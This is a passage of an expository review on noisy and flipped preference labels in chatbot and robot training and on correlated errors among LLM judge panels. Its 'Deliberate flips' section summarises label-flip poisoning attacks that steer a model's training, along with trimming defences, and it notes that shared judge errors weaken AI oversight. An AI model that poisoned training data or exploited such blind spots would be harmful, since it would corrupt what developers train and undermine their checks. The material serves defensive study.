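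As with Crowd-BT, the reversed ranking fits equally well unless the analyst assumes that most labels are right. The clean preferences must also follow a Bradley-Terry model. Most chatbot training data lack the chains of comparisons needed to check additivity, so a flexible model could fit the same records under many different flip rates.

### Flipping-aware DPO

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the flip rate from features of each pair while they train the chatbot. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, minimises

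−ln[(1 − ε(x)) · p + ε(x) · (1 − p)],

where p is the chatbot's current probability that the recorded winner is the better answer. This is the exact likelihood of the flipped records, with a separate rate for each pair. A logistic regression supplies the rate:

ε(x) = σ(ω₀ + ω · h(x)).

Here h(x) is a list of six features, and ω₀ and ω are weights to learn. The features are the average and the absolute difference, across the two answers, of three quantities:

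- length, because long answers are more work to read;
- log-probability under the chatbot, because people may struggle with unusual text;
- the chatbot's own DPO score for the answer, because a small difference suggests a close pair.

Swapping the two answers changes none of these features, so each pair has one flip rate whichever answer is truly better. The model therefore can't represent an annotator with a taste for long answers, who would reverse only the preferences for shorter ones. (Comparisons alone couldn't separate that taste from quality anyway.)

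Training starts with a warm-up. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual records, so an early version of the chatbot already disagrees with many of the flipped labels. The flip model uses these disagreements to learn which features are associated with flips. Training then alternates between a few batches that update the flip model and a few that update the chatbot.

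The estimated rate changes how strongly each record pulls on the chatbot. Relative to plain DPO, the pull is

(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

With ε = 0.2, a record has 60% of its usual influence if the chatbot assigns it a probability of 50%, and 23% if the probability is 10%. As in Crowd-BT, a record has no effect at ε = 0.5 and counts as evidence for the opposite preference above that.

Xu and colleagues prove that each half of the method works if the other half is already right. Given the true flip rates, the best-fitting chatbot is the one that clean data would give. Given the true preference probabilities, gradient descent converges quickly on the right flip weights if no pair is evenly matched and the features aren't redundant. Neither result shows that alternating between the halves reaches the right answer when both start out wrong.

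It did in the experiments. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that Pythia-1B, a small language model, ordered correctly after training with 0%, 20% or 40% of labels flipped. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with unusually large gaps between the two answers in each pair.

| Method | UltraFeedback, 0% | 20% | 40% | HH_Golden, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
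| Plain DPO | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 58.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 60.9 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 96.8 | 87.8 | 56.8 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 |

When 40% of labels were flipped, the constant-rate corrections helped little, while flipping-aware DPO lost almost no accuracy. The results were similar for larger models. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama 3.1 8B ordered 78.9% of pairs correctly with flipping-aware DPO and 65.0% with plain DPO.

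But the simulated flips suit the method unusually well. The researchers used a logistic model of the same kind to compute a flip probability for every pair, then reversed every label whose probability exceeded 0.8. This made every label in one region of the feature space wrong and left the rest untouched. A logistic regression can capture this pattern by finding the region's boundary, but a constant-rate correction can't describe it. The researchers did make the task harder by restricting the flip model to the length features. Real annotators are unlikely to be wrong every time on one kind of pair and never on another.

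The warm-up was essential. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up. Without it, accuracy was 77–85%, about the same as plain DPO. Presumably the flip model learns little from a chatbot that can't yet distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The benefit for the chatbot's own answers was less consistent. After training on HH_Golden with 40% flips, the flipping-aware DPO model's answers beat the starting model's 79% of the time, compared with 54% for robust DPO and 27% for plain DPO. On UltraFeedback the win rates were much closer, at 70% for flipping-aware DPO, 67% for conservative DPO and 64% for plain DPO.

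### Flips in simulated robot training

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tests whether software can find content-dependent flips without modelling them. The experiments use simulated robots that learn to walk or run. A teacher compares two short clips of movement, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the verdicts, and the robot learns to earn a high reward. The teacher is a script that knows the true reward, so the researchers can choose exactly which verdicts to reverse.

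They mainly tested RIME, a 2024 method designed for random flips. RIME accepts a label if the reward model's prediction roughly agrees with it, and reverses the label if the prediction strongly contradicts it. It therefore tends to miss flips on pairs to which the reward model gives similar scores, because these flips contradict the prediction only slightly.

The table shows the average final reward with RIME when 30% of labels were flipped:

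| Pairs with flipped labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips (raw distance) | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar clips (learned summary) | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Small predicted gap in reward | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Small gap and similar clips (raw) | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Small gap and similar clips (learned) | 267 | 433 | 150 |
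| Small gap and different forces | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Every content-dependent pattern did more damage than random flips on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but most did less on Walker. Each figure is an average of five runs, with standard deviations from 50 to 228, so many of these differences could be due to chance, though the drop from 473 to 182 on HalfCheetah is too large for that explanation. With 40% of labels flipped, the reward on HalfCheetah was 309 when the flips were random and 2 when they were on pairs with a small predicted gap.

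Li and colleagues infer from the lower rewards that these flips are harder to detect, but they don't report how many flipped labels RIME found, and some undetected flips can do more harm than others. They explain the force-based flips by suggesting that a simple, frequent pattern becomes easier to recognise as more labels follow it. The same effect may explain why flipping-aware DPO did no worse on UltraFeedback at 40% flips than at 20%.

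The study also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which make no attempt to remove noise. RIME came first in 6% of the HalfCheetah tests, 37% of the Walker tests and 44% of the Quadruped tests. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME did badly on HalfCheetah but better than an even share on the other two tasks. The researchers nevertheless take these results as evidence against explicit denoising. SURF was often the worst of the four, probably because it creates extra labels from its own reward model and so multiplies the teacher's errors.

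The simulated errors on close pairs are also more severe than human errors would be. The script reversed every label in the group with the smallest predicted gaps, whereas a person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time. Guessing would weaken what the reward model learns from those pairs but wouldn't train it to prefer the worse clip.

A test with real errors supports this. The researchers replaced the script with Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that read images, and compared the results with those from random flips at the same error rate. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the smallest model got 46% of verdicts wrong. The robot still reached a reward of −201, compared with −2,237 under random flips. (Zero would be close to perfect.) Most of the errors were on nearly identical images, where a wrong verdict does little harm. On a harder task, pushing a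 football into a goal, the three Qwen models were wrong 30–46% of the time, and no robot learned the task under either kind of error.

Labeling errors on close pairs can be much less or much more harmful than random errors. They do little harm when the two answers are almost equally good, but a lot when the answers differ in quality and the reward model scores them similarly, because those are the pairs where correct labels would improve the model most.

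### Deliberate flips

An attacker who can alter some labels produces the worst kind of content-dependent noise. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies how to train safely when someone may have reversed up to K labels and nobody knows which.

Yang and colleagues' defence applies to models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. In these models, reversing a label changes that record's contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount, which depends on how far apart the two answers' features are. The developer can compute the size of this change before training, and the attacker can't disguise it because it's the same whichever answer the label favours. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest possible changes, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither method tries to identify the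 reversed labels. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the flips can then move the model from the one trained on clean data. The limit accounts for the effect of discarding good records, and it holds only if K is at least the true number of flips.

They tested the defences on 160,000 pairs from SHP, a dataset of preferences from Reddit, with 30% of the labels flipped. This is a stress test and doesn't estimate how common such attacks are. The table gives the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained with plain DPO on clean labels, so 0 is best. The concentrated attack flipped labels only on the pairs that Trim-K removes, and the targeted attack was meant to steer the model toward a particular behaviour. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

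| Method | No flips | Random | Concentrated | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
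| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO is the best method under random flips and the worst in the table under both attacks. It was given the correct flip rate of 0.3, so a wrong rate doesn't explain its failure. At that rate, the correction multiplies each pair's distance from 50% by 2.5, which cancels the effect of random flips. Targeted flips push the records in a consistent wrong direction, and the correction amplifies that push too. Another defence, DR-DPO, gives less weight to records that the model fits poorly. It failed in much the same way, with a divergence of 1.066 under the targeted attack. Once the flipped labels have shaped the model, the poorly fitted records may be the clean ones, and DR-DPO would then give less weight to correct labels.

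Trim-K removes every flipped label in the concentrated attack, and the remaining 0.018 comes from losing 48,000 pairs. Under the targeted attack, it does slightly worse than no defence. It removes only 42% of the flipped labels, which lowers their share of the remaining data from 30% to just 25%, and it also discards about 28,000 clean pairs.

The penalty provides most of the protection against the targeted attack. It reduces the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130 without trimming, and adding trimming reduces it to 0.118. WDPO, which was designed for training data that differ from later use, did better, at 0.103. However, its divergence is almost the same with clean labels, random flips and both attacks, which suggests that it learns comparatively little from the labels. This stability comes with worse performance when there is no attack. In tests on three datasets, the penalised defences beat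 plain DPO when 20–30% of labels were flipped, but with fewer flips they could reduce performance more than the attack did.

These models learned only 384 weights on fixed text features, so they were far simpler than a chatbot. The divergence measures distance from the clean-data model, not how good the answers are.

### Is 39% of a human dataset wrong?

How much this matters depends on how many labels in real datasets are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, give very high estimates for two popular datasets, using Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a classifier's predictions suggest it is wrong.

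| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | humans and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | humans | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | humans | 39.0% |
| SHP | humans | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues describe the upper end of this range as severe corruption, but they report no human check of the flagged labels, and the two high figures have a simpler explanation. Their work concerns reward models that learn from a label on each individual answer, whereas HH-RLHF contains comparisons. The 321,600 records they list are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, so they appear to have split each pair into one answer labelled good and one labelled bad.

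Such labels can look wrong even when annotators make no mistakes. Suppose a developer draws both answers to each prompt from the same chatbot, and annotators always choose the better one. An answer that is better than 70% of the chatbot's answers then wins 70% of its comparisons. A classifier that sees only this answer should predict "good", which contradicts the label in the other 30% of comparisons. Averaged over all answers, a classifier that judged quality perfectly would contradict 25% of the labels, even though every label is correct. The figure would be higher if annotators sometimes chose the worse of two close answers, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

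The pattern across datasets fits this explanation. The three datasets with low figures have ratings of single answers, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, so a classifier given one answer has the information it needs. HelpSteer's labels also come from humans, so human carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a rate ten times as high in HH-RLHF. The figure for SHP is close to 50%, the share of labels a classifier would contradict if it had learned nothing, so it may mostly show that one answer alone doesn't predict the label.

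Even a comparison-based version of this check would not show why the classifier contradicts a label. The annotator may have made a mistake or hold a minority view, the answers may be nearly equal, or the classifier may be wrong. The check would also miss errors that follow a pattern, because the classifier can learn the pattern from the labels and reproduce it. If most annotators prefer the longer answer regardless of quality, the flagged labels will tend to come from the few who don't.

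Asking the same annotators twice would help separate slips from minority views, but it would not expose misleading pairs, because annotators may make the same mistake both times. Identifying those pairs requires an expert or a checkable fact.

The distinction matters for methods that drop suspicious records. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, ignores the labels that fit worst with those of similar answers, and they use Cleanlab's estimate to set the share it ignores. When 20% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF were flipped artificially, SelectiveRM raised the share of variance that the reward model explained from 64% to 77%. On HH-RLHF, the same rule would leave out 39% of the records, many of which may have correct labels or reflect sincere minority opinions.

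## Nine language-model judges that share their mistakes

Content-dependent errors do less harm if different annotators make them on different items, because the others can then outvote whoever is wrong. This is why developers put several LLM judges on a panel and take the majority verdict.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the ideal case in 1785. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each voter is right with the same probability p, above one half, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If p is 67.5%, the majority of three voters is right 75% of the time, of nine voters 87%, and of 51 voters more than 99%.

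Secret ballots are not enough to make votes independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Voters who never influence one another still share evidence, concepts and distractions, and anything misleading in these pushes them all toward the same mistake. LLM judges also vote separately, but their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

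### The effective number of votes

One way to measure the damage is to ask how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel. For each judge, write 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right. Let φ be the correlation between two judges' lists, averaged over all pairs of judges. The effective number of votes of k judges is then

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Dividing by 1 + (k − 1)φ accounts for the extra variance in an average of correlated values, such as verdicts that share a prompt.

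With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. If two judges are each wrong on 32.5% of items and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on 19% of items, compared with 11% for independent judges.

| Judges, φ = 0.391 | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 32 | 2.44 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| unlimited | 2.56 |

The ceiling is 1/φ, about 2.6 here, so no number of such judges is worth three independent ones.

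### The nine-judge experiment

The value 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Its nine judges came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3, and DeepSeek-V3.

The nine judges labeled items from three inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, had collected 100 human labels for every item. Kohli sampled 1,000 items per dataset, split equally among those with low, moderate and high human disagreement, and treated the majority human label as the right answer. A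 fourth test used 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that designates one answer in each pair as better.

To find out what the panel would achieve without shared mistakes, Kohli simulated an independent one:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge and group, tabulate how often the judge gives each label when the right label is entailment, neutral or contradiction.
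3. For each item, draw nine votes independently from these tables and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times.

The simulated judges are exactly as accurate as the real ones in each group, so if the real panel performs worse than the simulated one, the difference comes from the way the real judges' errors coincide.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
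| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Real panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Shortfall (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The best judge alone did better than the panel on three datasets and practically tied with it on MNLI. (The simulated panel reaches 94% on MNLI, and not the 87% of the two-answer case, because wrong votes can split between two labels.)

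All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous label would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

Kohli used a permutation test to check whether the correlation could arise just because some items are more contested than others. He shuffled each judge's errors among the items within each of the three groups. This preserves each judge's error rate and the tendency of all judges to do worse on contested items, but removes any other tendency to err on the same items. Over 10,000 shuffles, the average correlation was 0.060 and never came near the observed 0.391.

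Changing the prompt hardly helped. New wording, a reversed list of labels and more random sampling all left the MNLI panel with 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Mixing developers didn't help much either. The errors of two judges from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a larger gap but still little benefit from mixing families. They had 15 open-weight models assess true and false claims, and used simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation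 from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. How often two models err together depends on their error rates as well as the correlation, so pairing a model with one that is less similar but also less accurate may not reduce their shared errors.

The ceiling also held with a larger panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on the same three datasets and got 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli got with nine judges.

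### How much of the correlation is item difficulty?

If some items are hard, all judges will tend to miss them, and their errors will be correlated even if the judges have nothing else in common. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten groups of items instead of three. Even on the dataset where difficulty explains the most, about two-thirds of the shortfall remains unexplained.

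These estimates measure an item's difficulty by how much people disagree about it, which is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for an LLM. Two items in the same group can differ greatly in how many LLMs judge them wrongly, and neither the simulation nor the permutation test accounts for this.

Human disagreement is not the main cause of the judges' shared mistakes. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel of nine still had only 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 between the judges' errors.

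But difficulty for LLMs could account for nearly all of it. Suppose each item has its own probability that an LLM judge gets it right, and that the judges vote independently once this probability is fixed. If the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the average accuracy and φ determine how often any number of judges will be right. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used this model for juries made of repeated samples from one judge, and it predicted their accuracy to within 2 percentage points. For Kohli's panel on MNLI, with an average accuracy of 67.5% and φ = 0.391, it gives:

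| | Fully independent votes | Independent given the item | Kohli's panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 2.9% | 28.8% | 29.0% |
| All nine wrong | 0.004% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| Majority right | 87% | 71% | 72.0% |

(The first two columns count a majority as five right votes. The real panel could sometimes win with four, when the wrong votes split.)

The fit is close, which was not guaranteed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs of judges cannot, even in principle, determine how often all of them fail together. So the MNLI results look just like those of judges whose only common trait is finding the same items hard. The large correlation is real, but we can't tell from the votes alone whether it comes from shared training, shared habits of reasoning, or features of the items that would mislead any judge of this kind.

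The distinction makes little difference to someone deciding how many judges to pay for. In the fitted model, about 28% of MNLI items are misleading, meaning that most LLM judges get them wrong. More judges of the same kind can't correct those items, so the panel's accuracy levels off at about 72% however large it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that voters are more often right than wrong. Votes become independent once we hold fixed everything the voters share, but the second assumption then fails on some kinds of question.

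It does affect how to read the 22-point shortfall. The simulated panel gives each judge its average accuracy on every item in a group, so the simulation has almost no misleading items. This sets a very high benchmark, which a panel of people would probably miss too. On an item where the annotators split 55 to 45, the majority of nine randomly chosen people matches the overall majority only 62% of the time.

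Kohli reports that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes and concludes that the deficit is specific to LLMs. These panels are simulated by drawing ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100, so their members are independent by construction once the item is fixed. Ten of them still count as only 5.8 votes on MNLI because they all do worse on contested items. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.08, at which nine people would be worth 5.5 votes. The comparison shows that LLM judges err on the same items far more than human disagreement alone would produce, but it can't show whether real annotators share blind spots, because a blind spot common to most of the crowd would be part of the majority label.

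### Taking the human majority as the truth

Some answers counted as shared mistakes may not be wrong. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose MNLI and SNLI items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and collected new labels from 100 people for each. The new majority label differed from the original on 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. On the 51 MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, an average of 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's answer, and on 22 of those items no label had the support of half the annotators.

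Errors in the answer key also make independent judges look correlated, because every judge who is right about a mislabeled item is counted as wrong. For example, suppose nine independent judges are each actually wrong on 20% of items in a task with two possible answers. If the key is wrong on a random 15% of items, the measured correlation between the judges' errors is 0.22, and the panel appears to have 3.2 effective votes instead of nine.

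RewardBench is a useful check because its labels do not depend on a close human vote, and its correlation is the highest of the four. This is good evidence that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. But when judges are nearly always right, a few wrong labels can noticeably raise the measured correlation. Independent judges with a true error rate of 6% would show a correlation of 0.29 if 3% of the labels were wrong. All nine judges also leaned toward the answer labeled A on RewardBench, and a shared position bias makes judges err together when they see a pair in the same order.

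Li and colleagues compare how the 32 judges' votes are distributed across the labels with how the 100 people's votes are, without choosing a single right answer. They then calculate how many randomly chosen people would match the 100 equally closely. The result is 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI, and they estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise these figures above 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different measure, which counts the distinct directions in which the judges deviate, gives 4.2 to 6.5. All of these estimates are far below the panel's 32 votes, though some are somewhat above two.

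### Beating a typical judge is easier than beating the best one

These results seem to contradict the study that made panels popular. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) agreed with people better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

Most of the conflict disappears when the results are compared against the same baseline. Kohli's nine judges were right on 67.5% of MNLI items on average, so the panel's 72.0% beats the average member by 4.5 points. The panel doesn't beat its best member, but a developer can't identify that member without some trusted labels.

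Verga and colleagues list every panel member separately in their tables, although Kohli suggests that they compared the panel with the average judge. The panel narrowly beat its best member on two of three question-answering datasets. On Natural Questions, its agreement with people was 0.763 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.749 for Haiku and 0.627 for GPT-4. On the third dataset, it lost to Haiku (0.867 against 0.873). The panel also came closest to the Chatbot Arena ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78, compared with 0.73 for its best member.

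GPT-4 was easy to beat on Natural Questions, where telling it not to overthink raised its agreement from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's small gains over its best member are expected from three judges of similar skill whose errors partly overlap. Under the same beta model, three judges who are each right 80% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.39 are right 83% of the time together, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. When one judge is much better than the rest, as on SNLI, the others outvote it and the panel does worse than that judge alone.

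In newer tests, a panel of judges mostly does about as well as its best member. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences between chatbot answers containing advertisements. In two versions of the task, the majority vote of eight judges matched people on 47.9% and 50.4% of verdicts, compared with 48.1% and 50.3% for the best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the median grade of three or four judges on seven grading tasks, and the median did not clearly beat the most accurate judge on any of them. Apart from one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall in Kohli's experiment.

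### Models that agree when they are wrong

Nine judges are a small sample of the available models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
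|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random guessing would predict. Agreement was higher when models shared a developer or were more accurate. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, and a shared developer with 2.2 points more. Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, and this pattern gives little reason to expect more accurate successors to make more independent errors.

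The random baseline makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 75% of all mistakes and the other two share the rest equally, two independent models will agree on 59% of the questions they both miss, almost exactly the Helm figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this or for differences in difficulty. Tempting options might also explain why accurate models make the same mistakes, since the questions they still miss are likely to have especially tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key.

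Tempting wrong answers are a less plausible explanation for the extreme cases. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

Shared errors also distort how a judge grades other models, since it will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same one. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others, that judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that LLM judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. If all the judges on a panel make those mistakes, they will overrate the same models, and their agreement will make the ranking look more reliable than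 it is.

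## Vote-combining models that allow for dependent judges

Majority voting doesn't account for some judges being wrong more often than others, or for some tending to be wrong together. Statisticians have known since 1979 how to estimate judges' error rates from the votes alone. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also try to estimate which errors the judges share.

### Dawid and Skene's method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) studies errors in patient records. Observers may record different answers for the same patient, and nobody knows which answer is true. The method estimates the true answers and each observer's error rates together.

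For verdicts on pairs of answers, let the true label be 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if the second is. Each judge then has an error table with two unknown probabilities. The judge picks the first answer with probability α when the first is better, and the second answer with probability β when the second is better. The method alternates between labels and tables:

1. Guess each item's label from the share of votes for it.
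2. Fill in each judge's table by comparing its votes with the guesses. An item that is 70% likely to have label 1 counts as 0.7 of an item with label 1 and 0.3 of an item with label 0.
3. Use the tables to calculate a new probability for each item's label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this the EM algorithm, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

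Step 3 multiplies the odds that the first answer is better by a factor for each vote. Suppose a judge has α = 0.9 and β = 0.6, so it leans toward the first slot. Its vote for the first answer multiplies the odds by α/(1 − β) = 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and its vote for the second multiplies them by (1 − α)/β = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. The vote for the second answer shifts the odds more because a vote against the judge's usual leaning is stronger evidence. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the result is a weighted vote.

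Multiplying the odds is correct only under conditional independence.

### How one shared error counts several times

Suppose A and B are copies of one judge that is right 80% of the time, C is a separate judge that is right 90% of the time, and each answer is equally likely to be better before the votes are seen. A and B pick the first answer, and C picks the second. B's vote adds nothing once we know A's, so the odds that the first answer is better are 4/9, or a 31% chance, and C is probably right. Treating all three votes as independent would count A's vote twice and give odds of 4 × 4 / 9 = 1.78, or a 64% chance that the first answer is better.

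That calculation used the true error rates, and estimating them from the votes makes matters worse. Independent judges who sometimes err would sometimes disagree, but A and B never do, so the model can fit their votes only if neither is ever wrong. With unlimited data, the method therefore treats the copies' verdict as the truth and estimates accuracies of 100% for A and B and 74% for C, which is how often C agrees with them. These estimates fit the votes perfectly, but the combined verdict is right 80% of the time, while C alone would be right 90% of the time.

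Real judges are not exact copies, but estimates this extreme do occur. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which presents software for such models, warns that the EM algorithm often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in some of Dawid and Skene's own examples. (Small samples can also cause this.)

### A coupling for each pair of judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a formula that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Write J_j = 1 if judge j votes for label 1, and J_j = 0 otherwise. When the true label is y, the probability of a whole pattern of votes is

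P(J | y) = exp( Σ h_j(y) · J_j + Σ W_jk(y) · J_j · J_k ) / Z(y),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges.

- h_j(y) is the term for judge j. The higher it is, the more readily the judge votes 1.
- W_jk(y) is the coupling between judges j and k. A positive coupling makes them vote 1 together more often than their separate terms would imply, and a negative one makes this rarer.
- Z(y) makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1.

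If every coupling is zero, this is Dawid and Skene's model. Otherwise, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that the true label is 1:

b + Σ [h_j(1) − h_j(0)] · J_j + Σ [W_jk(1) − W_jk(0)] · J_j · J_k.

The constant b contains the Z terms and the overall frequency of each label.

If the couplings are the same under both labels, the last sum is zero and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights from Dawid and Skene's. Their weight for a judge measures how informative its vote is on its own, while h_j(1) − h_j(0) measures what the vote adds once the other votes are known.

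If the couplings depend on the true label, the products J_j · J_k remain, so the rule is quadratic in the votes. The weight of one judge's vote, and even its sign, can then depend on how another judge voted.

### A confident wrong answer from three annotators

Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with shared couplings and equally common labels. Annotators 1 and 3 have a positive coupling (4.5), while annotator 2 has negative couplings with both (−2.7 and −4.8). Annotator 1 votes 0, and the other two vote 1.

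| Annotator | Votes 1 when the truth is 0 | Votes 1 when the truth is 1 | Vote | Effect on the odds of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 28.0% | 0 | × 8.5 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 38.3% | 1 | × 13.8 |
| 3 | 98.0% | 25.5% | 1 | × 0.26 |

The last column assumes independence. Its entries multiply to about 30, so the independent model gives label 1 a probability of 97%. But this pattern of votes has a probability of 0.48% when the true label is 0 and 0.019% when it is 1, so the correct probability of label 1 is 4%.

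The independent model mainly misweights annotator 2, who tends to vote 1 when the others vote 0. Since the others usually vote against the truth, a 1 from annotator 2 suggests label 1 on its own. But among items where annotator 1 votes 0 and annotator 3 votes 1, annotator 2 votes 1 on 7.4% of those with true label 0 and only 0.9% of those with true label 1, so given the other two votes, a 1 from annotator 2 is evidence for label 0. Annotator 2's weight in the weighted vote is +3.1 under independence and −2.1 with the couplings.

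The example makes the independent rule look worse than it is overall. This pattern occurs on only one item in 400, and over all items the independent rule is wrong 16.2% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best possible rule. The panel is also unusual, since annotators 1 and 3 are right only 18% and 14% of the time.

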